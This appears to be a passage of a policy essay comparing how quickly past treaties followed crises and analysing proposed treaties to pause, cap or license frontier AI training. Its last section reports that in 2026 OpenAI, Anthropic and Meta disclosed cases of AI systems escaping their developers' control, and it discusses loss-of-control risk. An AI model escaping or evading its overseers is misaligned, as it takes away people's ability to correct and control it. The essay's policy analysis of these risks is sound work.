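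In the example, the penalty costs nothing to impose. Refusing to trade usually hurts both sides, so outsiders may not believe the threat. With CFCs the threat was easy to believe, because an import ban protected the members' own producers from foreign competitors. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, describes another threat that worked. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel in breach of world trade rules. The European Union prepared to retaliate with tariffs on politically sensitive goods such as citrus fruit from Florida, a closely contested state, with an election less than a year away. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start.

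Trade penalties don't always help. Eichner and Pethig (2015), in *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?*, modelled an embargo against countries that stay out of a climate agreement. Depending on how much the countries differed, the embargo could save an agreement that would otherwise have collapsed, or it could be unnecessary, ineffective or even counterproductive. Barrett adds that, for climate, it is hard to work out how much carbon went into each imported product. CFCs were easier to police because customs officers could look for a short list of chemicals. The Institute of Directors' *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures* therefore recommends separate agreements for narrow economic sectors, and cites the ozone treaty and the treaty on pollution from ships as models.

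In Barrett's view, a climate treaty has to attract members, make them comply, and require them to change their behaviour substantially. Negotiators can easily get one or two of these by giving up the rest. Nearly every state joined the framework convention on climate change and none has broken it, but it doesn't oblige anyone to cut emissions. Kyoto required Canada to cut its emissions to 6 percent below their 1990 level. In 2005 its emissions were about 30 percent above that target, and the treaty had no penalty that could change the government's mind. The Montreal Protocol managed all three, though it had the advantage that its most powerful member wanted deep cuts anyway.

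It is harder to say how much the payments to developing countries contributed. *Lessons from Ozone* claims that the Multilateral Fund "does the most work" of any part of the treaty. Barrett is more doubtful about money by itself. If nothing compels rich countries to pay, they must be persuaded to fund cuts elsewhere, just as they would have to be persuaded to cut their own emissions. China and India joined soon after governments created the fund, which suggests that it mattered to them, but the trade restrictions were also starting to take effect in those years. The fund came three years after the protocol's adoption, so although it helps explain why almost every state eventually joined, it can't explain why the first group agreed after nine months of talks.

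## Whether these conditions explain the speed

The ozone talks addressed a health risk, involved only a handful of producers, built on a framework convention, and included a superpower that wanted deep cuts. Any of these conditions could have made the talks fast, and a single case can't show which mattered. Comparing several cases can help, but only if some are failures and the researcher judges each condition without considering the outcome. Most writers on fast treaties start from the successes and work backwards to explain them.

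### Lists drawn up in hindsight

The Option Space has one of the more careful lists. It compared Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and Covid-19, and concluded that a warning shot is more likely to lead to an international agreement if five conditions already hold:

- an established institution can convene states and draft a text
- the evidence of what caused the harm is clear
- the harm crosses borders
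- the main governments' incentives are aligned
- a technical or policy response is ready to use

The comparison is stronger for including crises that produced little. But five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and four cases can't rule out many rival explanations. The two quick successes came a year apart, during a thaw between Moscow and Washington, and the thaw alone would distinguish them from the two disappointments about as well as all five conditions do. The Option Space calls its result "a rough map of what might matter, not a predictive model", which seems right.

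The paper's selection was limited to well-documented cases that people in AI governance often cite. This leaves out disasters that people don't generally associate with treaties. The gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people in December 1984, yet governments did not adopt a worldwide treaty on major industrial accidents until 1993.

Hindsight also affects how writers judge the conditions, because once they know that the treaty worked, they can easily conclude that the politics were aligned and the solution was ready. In 1985 few observers would have called the Reagan administration favourable to a strict environmental treaty, and The Option Space itself calls the administration's support surprising. It also says DuPont already had profitable alternatives to CFCs, but according to Falkner's history, the best coolant for refrigerators was still years from commercial production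 when governments signed.

The Option Space gets some dates wrong. The Montreal Protocol came 13 years after the first warning, not 14, and Soviet experts gave their full account of Chernobyl four months after the explosion, not three. The largest error concerns the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which the paper uses to show how long states take without a ready institution. The convention entered into force in 1980, not 1969, so the process took 31 years, not 20. Even with the correct date it is a poor example, because a standing UN body, the International Law Commission, prepared the draft.

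How much a crisis seems to have achieved also depends on how long afterward you judge it. Three Mile Island produced no treaty, but it led American power companies to found an institute in December 1979 that inspects their plants and compares their performance. By the end of the next decade, after Chernobyl, nuclear operators around the world had set up an association on the same model, which makes the response to Three Mile Island look more like a first step than a failure.

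### The financial crisis and WannaCry

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., Chatham House, 2026) compares three crises that drew very different responses: the 2007–08 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack and Covid-19. The comparison is based on interviews and published material.

Wilkinson and colleagues count the response to the 2008 financial crisis as a success. Central banks and finance ministries rescued failing banks, and the G20, a group of large economies, became the main forum for coordinating policy. Governments turned an existing forum of regulators into the Financial Stability Board, and regulators agreed on new rules, known as Basel III, that require banks to hold more capital against losses. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the success to four conditions: the crisis harmed all the major economies, the institutions already existed,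 officials understood how the trouble was spreading, and emergency powers let a few officials act without the usual approvals.

Regulators published Basel III in December 2010, 27 months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. It suggests that a crisis can quickly produce an agreement that makes costly demands on a powerful industry, but the agreement isn't a treaty. A committee of central bankers and supervisors wrote it, and each country decides whether and when to put it into its own law. The poorer countries that suffered from the crisis had little say in the rules, which was unfair but probably saved time.

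The first of the four conditions is doubtful. Canada and Australia had no major bank failure in the crisis and still adopted the rules. Chernobyl's fallout did far more damage in Europe than in the United States, but both accepted the conventions. States can agree without being harmed equally, though unequal harm may make it easier for some of them to hold out.

WannaCry was a program that locked a computer's files and demanded payment. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. In Britain, hospitals cancelled appointments and diverted ambulances. The attack cost the National Health Service £92 million, and one estimate of the worldwide cost is about $8 billion. A security researcher stopped the spread that evening by registering a web address.

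Britain centralised its response to cyber emergencies after the attack, but little changed internationally beyond some clearer statements that hospitals are off limits. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute this to the lack of any international institution with jurisdiction. A simpler explanation is that nobody needed a treaty. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, and any organisation could protect itself by installing it. A ready solution makes an international agreement more likely only if countries need each other to carry it out.

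### The Titanic and outer space

The British liner *Titanic* sank in the North Atlantic on 15 April 1912. It had lifeboat places for 1,178 of the roughly 2,200 people on board, and about 1,500 died. A nearby ship's radio operator had gone to bed before the distress calls began. Thirteen states met in London in November 1913 and signed the first International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea on 20 January 1914, 21 months after the sinking. The convention required lifeboat places for everyone on board and a continuous radio watch on larger ships. It also set up a shared patrol to look for ice.

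Governments had no standing organisation for shipping in 1912 and did not create one until after the Second World War. Britain invited the other maritime states to a conference. The signatories included Germany and Austria-Hungary, which were at war with France and Russia, also signatories, seven months later. So a fast treaty required neither a specialised agency nor friendly relations. The disaster made the remedy obvious, and shipping companies could afford it. They also had reason to want common rules, because a company that paid for extra lifeboats and radio operators did not want to compete with foreign companies that had not.

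An existing forum could still save time. A conference on radio had been scheduled before the *Titanic* sailed. It opened in June 1912, and by 5 July the delegates had agreed that ships must accept each other's radio messages whatever equipment they carried. They reached this agreement less than three months after the sinking, while the safety convention took 21 months.

The safety convention was due to take effect in July 1915, but the war prevented it, and governments negotiated a replacement in 1929. The process took about two decades if counted from the sinking until a convention took effect.

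No disaster prompted the Outer Space Treaty. In May 1966 President Lyndon Johnson called for a treaty on the exploration of the Moon and other celestial bodies. The United States and the Soviet Union both submitted drafts in June, and the UN General Assembly endorsed an agreed text in December. The treaty forbids states from claiming territory in space or putting nuclear weapons into orbit.

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the Outer Space Treaty quickly because they had already accepted most of its principles in non-binding UN resolutions in 1963, and because it required little of them. Neither had landed anyone on the Moon, and missiles on the ground could deliver a warhead more cheaply and accurately than bombs in orbit. Each country gave up something it had little use for in return for the same promise from its rival. Such deals may be easiest to reach before anyone has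 invested in what they forbid.

### The pandemic agreement

If severity were enough to produce a fast treaty, Covid-19 should have produced one. The official death count is more than seven million, and estimates of the true toll range from 19 to 36 million. The harm was immediate and reached every country, and nearly all of them already belonged to the World Health Organization (WHO).

WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, and its members agreed to negotiate a new accord on 1 December 2021. Reaching that mandate took 22 months, longer than governments took to agree on the whole *Titanic* convention. WHO's *World Health Assembly Special Session Wrap Up* (2021) gives the members' deadline as May 2024, which they missed by a year. A committee approved the Pandemic Agreement by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement* (2025)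 lists Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Russia among the countries that abstained. The full Assembly adopted the agreement by consensus on 20 May 2025. The United States had announced that it was leaving WHO and took no part.

To reach agreement, the negotiators postponed the hardest part, the terms of a system for "pathogen access and benefit-sharing". Under this system, countries that find a dangerous pathogen share samples and genetic sequences quickly, and receive some of the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. The terms will go into an annex that was due in May, when members asked for another year. WHO (2026) confirmed that month that states can't sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is finished.

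A ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026 without a final text. Three more rounds are planned for January to March 2027, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026), and members aim to finish by the Assembly in May 2027. Even if they meet that date, states will only be able to start signing more than seven years after the emergency began. The urgency has gone. Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026), written for the Third World Network, an advocacy group, reports that some delegations said after the September round that there was no reason to rush, given the stakes.

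The Option Space and Wilkinson and colleagues both emphasise the dispute over where the virus came from. That dispute damaged relations between Washington and Beijing and may well have delayed the start of talks, but it has little to do with the delay to the annex. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* describes richer countries pressing for anonymous access to genetic sequences, while poorer ones fear handing over the data with no guarantee of getting the vaccines. They would have the same quarrel even if everyone agreed on the origin of Covid-19, because it is about who pays and who benefits. A government that promised to share vaccines would also have to keep that promise while its own citizens were queuing for them.

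Wilkinson and colleagues also blame WHO's weakness, since it had no enforcement power. But the IAEA couldn't compel states to run their reactors safely in 1986 either. Perhaps the IAEA seems to have been strong enough and WHO too weak because we know how each case turned out.

Existing rules did change faster. WHO members revised the International Health Regulations in May 2005, about two years after the SARS outbreak. The regulations bind every member that doesn't opt out, and the revision obliges governments to report a much wider range of outbreaks. Members amended the regulations again in May 2024, a year before they adopted the new agreement, according to The Independent Panel's *It's time to deliver a PABS Annex* (2026). The Option Space accurately counts SARS among the crises that led to no new binding treaty, but a binding revision within 26 months is fairly quick. Like the other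 quick results, it followed long preparation, since members had asked for the revision in 1995.

### Climate change

Climate change kills people through heat, and its victims attract wide sympathy, from polar bears to the inhabitants of low-lying islands. The public became alarmed in June 1988, when the NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Senate during a heatwave that global warming had begun. The treaty talks were quick, opening in February 1991 and producing the framework convention in May 1992, but the convention did not oblige anyone to cut emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits only for industrialised countries, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each government choose its own target.

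Wilkinson and colleagues say these commitments fall short of the problem because of disagreement about its cause, differing interests, and the difficulty of winning support for expensive measures. Cost seems the most important of these. The evidence that people are warming the planet has grown much stronger since 1997, yet governments have moved from Kyoto's binding limits to targets they set themselves. Governments did adopt stricter limits on ozone-depleting chemicals once scientists had established the cause of the damage, but by then companies also had replacements for most uses of CFCs.

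### The cases side by side

The table compares the cases against the conditions, ordered from the fastest agreement to the slowest, with the crises that produced no treaty last. Times are measured from the salient event to adoption. "Affordable remedy" means that some measure would have dealt with the problem without much burden on the main governments. Many entries are debatable. The table leaves out political alignment because, in most cases, the best evidence that governments were willing to sign is that they did.

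| Case | Time to adoption | Depth | Immediate harm | Health linkage | Sympathetic target | Affordable remedy | Ready institution | Clear attribution | Cross-border harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, 1986 (warning and assistance) | 5 months | Shallow | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outer space, 1966 | 7 months from proposal, no event | Shallow | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | – | No |
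| *Titanic*, 1912 | 21 months | Moderate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| SARS, 2003 | 26 months | Moderate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Financial crisis, 2008 | 27 months | Moderate, not binding | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | 28 months | Moderate, later deep | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Forecast |
| Climate change, 1988 | 4 years | Shallow | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Forecast |
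| Landmines, 1992 | 5 years from first call | Deep | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Bypassed | Yes | Partly |
| Covid-19, 2020 | Over 5 years | Shallow, unfinished | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Disputed | Yes |
| Sandoz fire, 1986 | Over 5 years | Moderate | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chernobyl, 1986 (reactor safety) | 8 years | Fairly shallow | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
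| Fallout, 1954 | 9 years | Moderate | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Whaling, 1972 | 10 years from first call | Deep for a few | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | No treaty | – | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fukushima, 2011 | No treaty | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| WannaCry, 2017 | No treaty | – | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

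Sixteen cases are too few for statistics, but even one can show that a condition isn't necessary for speed, if the agreement was quick without it, or isn't sufficient, if the agreement was slow or failed with it. This only works if the entry for that case is right, so a conclusion that rests on several cases is safer.

Immediacy, health linkage and sympathetic targets explain speed least well. Covid-19 had all three, and governments still haven't finished the pandemic agreement. Parents worried about fallout in milk for years before the test ban. Ozone loss had no identifiable victims in 1987, and the financial crisis had no direct link to health, but governments reached agreement within two and a half years in both cases. These three conditions mainly help explain why a problem gets ministers' attention, and sometimes which solution the public will accept, but they do little to explain whether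 governments will agree once they start negotiating.

A ready institution helps, and probably saves months or years. But states agreed on the *Titanic* convention without one, and they sometimes move faster by leaving the existing forum, as they did for the mine ban. Clear attribution also helps, and probably matters more as the obligations get heavier. Governments agreed to halve CFC use while the cause of the ozone hole was still in doubt, but agreed to end CFC use only after scientists had established the cause.

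Cross-border harm is close to necessary for agreements that respond to a crisis. All five agreements reached within three years of a crisis involved actual or forecast harm in several countries. The Outer Space Treaty involved no such harm, but it wasn't a response to a crisis. These cases may share a broader condition, which is that each government needed other governments to act. WannaCry spread to more countries than most disasters do, but it didn't create that need.

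Of these conditions, an affordable remedy has the best support. The best evidence comes from the treaties that followed Chernobyl. Governments agreed on the cheap duties within five months of the accident, but the rules for reactors took eight years. Negotiators of the pandemic agreement have adopted the easier text but are still arguing about the expensive annex. Basel III is a partial exception because its rules were costly to banks, though governments could delay or alter them.

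The test ban required countries to give up little, but that wasn't enough to secure it, since Khrushchev refused much the same deal three times before the Cuban crisis gave him reasons to accept it. A treaty binds only states that consent to it, so the willingness of the main governments is necessary almost by definition. Listing it as a condition explains little unless someone can say in advance what would produce it. The mine ban's supporters instead went ahead without the unwilling states. This achieved a good deal because many of the states that joined had mines to destroy. The same approach would achieve much less if nearly all the dangerous activity took place in countries that stayed out.

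## What a treaty to pause or license frontier AI would contain

Unlike the mine ban, an AI treaty would achieve little without the United States and China, where most frontier AI development happens. The recent proposals therefore all assume that both would join, but they disagree about what to forbid, who should decide, and when the restrictions should end.

A fixed pause stops training above a limit until a set date. A conditional pause lets training continue unless an official body finds the risk unacceptable. A standing ban lasts until governments agree to lift it. Licensing requires permission for each training run or release. Real drafts combine these measures. The most detailed one bans the largest training runs and licenses medium-sized ones.

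Nearly all the proposals use a compute threshold, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before it is trained. More computation tends to produce a more capable model, and governments can count the chips that do it. But the proposed thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations, a ten-thousandfold difference.

### A pause that depends on a finding

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals and proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test models, would examine each model above a compute threshold during its development, with access to its inner workings. Accredited auditors would check the developer's security and risk management. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much computation each one uses. If an institute found the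 risk unacceptable, the government would have to ensure that development paused.

A government that expected its companies to pass would find this fairly easy to sign, because the main burden, as with the 1986 duty to warn of nuclear accidents, arises only when something goes wrong. That burden would be far heavier than giving a warning, because the government would have to stop one of its leading companies, perhaps while a rival country's companies carried on.

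The central provision also contains two standards that can conflict. Institutes "should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk", but states have to pause development only if the institutes determine that the model does pose one. If an institute is unsure, the first standard would hold the model back, but states would not have to pause its development.

Institutes will often be unsure how dangerous a system is. Britain's has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe, and small changes to a test's wording can change the result. Scholefield and colleagues also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model which fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but that passing is only weak evidence of danger. A model might answer biology questions well and still be no help to a novice trying to build a weapon. Righetti suggests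 working backwards from evidence that would persuade a government, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon.

An institute may get deep access only to models built in its own country, so governments would have to accept each other's verdicts. The nuclear notification convention has a similar weakness, because the country where an accident happens decides whether to report it. The proposed provisions allow for international inspectors but leave enforcement to each state. They include no rules for countries outside the treaty or for members that want to leave.

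### A ban above a compute threshold

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is an early draft of such a treaty. It would ban AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ calculations and require safety rules for those trained with at least 10²¹. Members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limits. A future agency could lift the ban if it had "compelling evidence" that it could build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence safely. The draft left creating that agency to later talks.

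The most detailed text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. They think building it before anyone can control it would plausibly lead to human extinction.

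Their draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ calculations. That is about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, and between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit by mid-2025. The draft lets people keep running these models but limits further training, whereas Miotti's would have banned possessing and using them.

Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need a licence. The developer must disclose all its code and data and use only methods on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector must both be on site, and each must approve the run in writing. Requiring both approvals avoids the loophole in the whaling convention, which let each government issue permits to its own whalers.

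Within 120 days of the agreement's start, owners must place any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The reason for choosing 16 is how long a hidden cluster would need:

time = calculations ÷ (number of chips × speed of each × share of that speed achieved)

An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision calculations a second, so 16 of them running at half speed do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. They would reach a total of 10²² calculations in about a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴.

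AI would keep advancing under a limit on computation alone, because training methods improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, in just over four years a training run of 10²² calculations would achieve what now takes 10²⁴, and it would not need a licence. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on more efficient AI chips. Officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they work, and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that the treaty would fail without it.

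A council initially made up of the United States and China would govern the agreement by consensus. Inspections of suspicious sites would also require consensus, so as the draft is worded, either country could block an inspection on its own territory. Each would still have its own intelligence services, and the agreement's technical staff would have to share everything they learn with both countries.

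Countries outside the agreement normally couldn't buy AI chips or the machines that make them, though they could rent monitored chips in member countries. Like the ozone treaty's trade restrictions, this gives outsiders a reason to join. The draft goes much further by letting members sabotage or bomb facilities as a last resort if any country, member or not, appears to be building superintelligence. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

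### Permits for training and release

David Manheim, a policy researcher who supports a moratorium, has compared licensing to building regulation. A builder submits plans, officials check them against the building code, and inspectors examine the finished building before anyone moves in. For AI, a regulator would assess the likely risks of a planned model before training and test the finished model before release. A moratorium of this kind stops only the models that have not passed, and developers have to show that theirs are safe.

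The comparison is weakest where it relies on a building code, because inspectors know a lot about why buildings fall down and nobody has comparable knowledge of advanced AI. A regulator that required proof of safety would have to refuse almost every powerful model, which would turn licensing into a ban, but if it accepted less it would often be guessing. Manheim worries more that the criteria will be too weak than too strict.

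Scholefield and colleagues describe an international licensing system proposed by Robert Trager and others, who suggest a threshold of 10²⁴ operations of training compute. Governments would license companies to train models above the threshold, and cloud providers could refuse to serve unlicensed companies. An international organisation would certify countries that met its standards, and certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones.

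### When the restrictions would end

Proposals for AI treaties contain much more about what to restrict than about when to stop. Finke (2026), a July workshop paper in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, addresses the second question. It assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to cap training computation, while some countries outside the agreement could still develop frontier AI.

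Finke grades possible exit conditions on how accurately they track whether the danger has fallen, how easily everyone can verify that they have been met, how much freedom they leave governments, and whether they have worked in earlier treaties.

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | National freedom | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
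| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress on safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Members set the conditions later | – | – | High | Medium |

These grades are one author's judgement, but they show why the choice is difficult. A fixed end date has the best record in past treaties, but reaching it is almost no evidence that AI has become safer. Companies could also spend the last months preparing for a burst of training. People care most about progress on safety, but experts disagree about how to measure it. An absence of incidents is easier to check, but someone who wanted to prolong the restrictions could cause an incident on purpose, and good behaviour by restricted models is little evidence that more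 powerful ones would behave well.

Finke recommends a cap that lasts five years while a new organisation works out conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would have to address AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse, and severe disruption to society. If members could not agree on them in time, they could extend the cap by two years or end it.

The model for this is the Vienna Convention on ozone, in which governments promised research because they were not ready to promise cuts. Finke instead puts the restrictions first and uses the research to determine when they can end. This would probably make the treaty harder to agree quickly than the Vienna Convention was, because governments would have to accept restrictions from the start.

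The two texts also differ in what happens if members deadlock. Under Finke's plan, the cap appears to lapse if members agree on neither the conditions nor an extension, which would favour governments that want to resume training. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the ban continues until both the United States and China agree to change it, which would favour governments that want to keep it. A country that expected to lead after the restrictions ended would therefore have good reason to prefer Finke's version.

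Both proposals let a member withdraw if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. Finke proposes four months' notice, because the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about that long and members might need to respond to an outsider that was catching up. Scher and colleagues require 12 months' notice, during which the departing country must give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. They expect members to stop an outsider from catching up, so they see less need for members to be able to leave quickly.

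| | Fixed pause (Finke) | Conditional pause (Scholefield and colleagues) | Standing ban (Scher and colleagues) | Licensing (Trager and others) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Obligations on states** | Cap training computation | Audit models above a threshold and pause those that pose unacceptable risk | Ban the largest runs, license medium ones, restrict research | License training above a threshold and meet international standards |
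| **Verification** | Left to other proposals | Audits, cloud reporting, chip tracking, inspections | Declared chip sites, inspectors, intelligence, interviews | An international body certifies countries |
| **Non-parties** | Pressure to join | No rule | No AI chips by default, force as a last resort | Restricted trade in AI products |
| **Exit** | Five years, then agreed conditions, a two-year extension or an end; four months' notice to leave | No rule for leaving the treaty | No end date; 12 months' notice and surrender of chips to leave | No end date needed, since officials decide case by case |

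### How the proposals use precedent

The AI proposals mostly cite old treaties to show that states have accepted similar provisions before, rather than that states are likely to accept the proposed ones.

Scher and colleagues give precedents for nearly every article. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made countries scrap warships, to show that countries have accepted limits below what they already had. Their example of a numerical limit is a 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. START I, a 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, is their precedent for exchanging site locations, and the Chemical Weapons Convention is their precedent for inspections at short notice. They mention the Montreal Protocol because Congress changed American law to carry it out.

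Scher and colleagues write that precedent shows their plan can be put into effect, "not that it will be effective", and that the political will for it does not exist. But they claim that precedents show similar mechanisms to be politically feasible, which is too strong for some of the treaty's articles. To support the use of force, they cite a cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme and the Israeli and American air strikes of 2025. Those cases show that states attack programmes they fear, but not that a state would sign a promise not to retaliate. They acknowledge that the duty to surrender chips on leaving the treaty goes beyond any precedent they readily found.

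These precedents also do not suggest that agreement would be quick. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated START I on and off for nine years.

Miotti borrowed principles from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Scholefield and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency as a possible model for an institution, the Chemical Weapons Convention for inspections, and the UN climate convention as an example of a framework treaty. They also discuss whether governments would agree at all, and say people may respond only to concrete harm. They therefore want companies to report AI incidents, partly so that the public and officials notice them.

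Finke surveyed the exit rules of eight treaties or groups of treaties, including those on nuclear arms, biological weapons, ozone and climate, and found none that listed specific achievements that would end the treaty. The rules mainly cover how a dissatisfied member can leave. Finke says Japan gave notice to end one of the treaties, the Washington Naval Treaty, after 24 years, but Japan did so in 1934, 12 years after signing.

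Finke comes closer to the second claim by arguing that fear of nuclear war led governments to accept intrusive inspections. The paper assumes that governments negotiating over AI would be about as worried about it as governments in the 1960s were about nuclear war. Its main support for this is a 2023 statement by leading figures in AI, who do not speak for governments. The assumption also covers only governments already willing to negotiate, so it can't show how likely governments are to start negotiating.

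### How a moratorium could fail

Manheim lists several ways a moratorium treaty could go wrong. Governments might reject it, adopt it and still fail to stop some dangerous systems, or restrict AI more than they should. A treaty might also help those who ignore it, as with nuclear weapons, where Canada followed the rules and has none while North Korea has them. Manheim replies that the Non-Proliferation Treaty still slowed the spread of nuclear technology, and that members of an AI treaty would loosen their own limits if outsiders were racing ahead. He accepts that failed talks could draw effort away from national laws and industry standards, and wants people to pursue both alongside a treaty.

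Other objections apply even if a treaty succeeds. Chips and better methods could accumulate during a short pause, allowing companies to make a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ended. Manheim agrees, and thinks a simple fixed-term pause would be useless and damaging. Finke's plan would carry some of this risk if the cap lapsed after five years. Critics also fear that enforcement could lead to nuclear war. Manheim answers that a treaty cannot start a war automatically, because governments still have to choose to fight.

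He is least convincing on the danger that restrictions might outlast their purpose. He thinks there is essentially no way a treaty could stop everyone from building AI that they all agree is beneficial, because governments guard their independence and can change the rules. That may be true if they all agree, but the whaling moratorium has lasted partly because lifting it takes a three-quarters majority. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a single country could keep the ban in place, and a country that left would face far worse consequences than Japan did when it left the whaling commission.

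During the debate, Manheim also conceded that a full moratorium would be harder to achieve than his comparison with nuclear weapons had suggested. He came to think that most of the disagreement is about forecasts, especially of how hard it will be to make advanced AI do what people intend, and that many on both sides share the same values. If so, evidence about how AI systems behave could change people's positions. He would still start negotiating before that evidence convinces the sceptics, because governments can abandon an unnecessary treaty more easily than they can produce one in a hurry.

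## Whether an AI crisis would move the public and governments

Manheim came to think that most of the disagreement about a moratorium is about forecasts. If so, a clear case of AI systems escaping their developers' control should change some minds. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed such a case, and Anthropic and Meta reported similar ones. By early December heads of government were warning about the danger, AI companies had paused some of their own work, and the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. But nobody had opened talks on a treaty to limit frontier AI.

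AI already does some immediate harm to the health of people the public wants to protect. But advocates of a pause are mainly trying to prevent other harms.

### Immediate harm from AI

They most fear that people will lose control of AI systems far more capable than today's. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at the company, put the chance of that above 10 percent, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Britain's AI Security Institute is more cautious. Prime Minister Andy Burnham quoted a letter from the institute to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. Officials wrote that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", but stressed that they were highly uncertain (The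 Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

On these accounts, the danger may be only a few years away, but nobody can perceive it and no government has yet suffered any harm from it. The ozone negotiators of 1987 also relied on a forecast, and a much longer-range one, but scientists could check it every year by measuring ozone and chlorine. Researchers can test whether an AI model follows instructions, but they have no agreed measure of how close people are to losing control of AI.

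Cyberattacks are much more immediate. In late November 2026 an attack led Britain's work and pensions ministry to take services offline. Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted it, and that Britain's cyber security agency had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He gave no breakdown, and investigators had not established who attacked the ministry, according to International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Reports may also have increased partly because victims started looking for signs of AI. A string of technical failures elsewhere had disrupted work and travel, and the agency had told the country to prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years (Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026)).

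In attacks like these, though, people use AI as a tool. A pause would stop developers from training more capable models, but attackers could keep using existing ones. Repairing software and restricting access to the strongest models would help sooner, and a government can do much of both without a treaty.

Fear of cyberattacks can also be an argument against a pause. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. A serious AI-assisted attack might well persuade some governments to speed up their AI programmes, whereas fallout from Chernobyl gave no government a reason to build reactors faster.

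### From AI to illness and death

AI could harm people's health in several ways, which differ in how easily the public can trace the harm back to AI and in which policy each one supports.

| Harm | Causal chain | Victims so far | Most direct remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots and self-harm | Short: a vulnerable user confides in a chatbot, which responds badly | Individual cases | Rules on the product |
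| Cyberattacks on hospitals | Short: systems fail and patients wait | Disruption, some of it before modern AI | Better defences |
| Biological weapons | Fairly short: a model helps someone make a pathogen, which spreads | None known | Safeguards on models and laboratories |
| Loss of control | Long and disputed | None | A pause or licensing |

Biological weapons are the best health argument for restricting frontier models. Most people remember a pandemic, and they don't need to understand AI to see why a machine that helps with such weapons would be dangerous. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this case to the UN Security Council on 23 September. He suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)).

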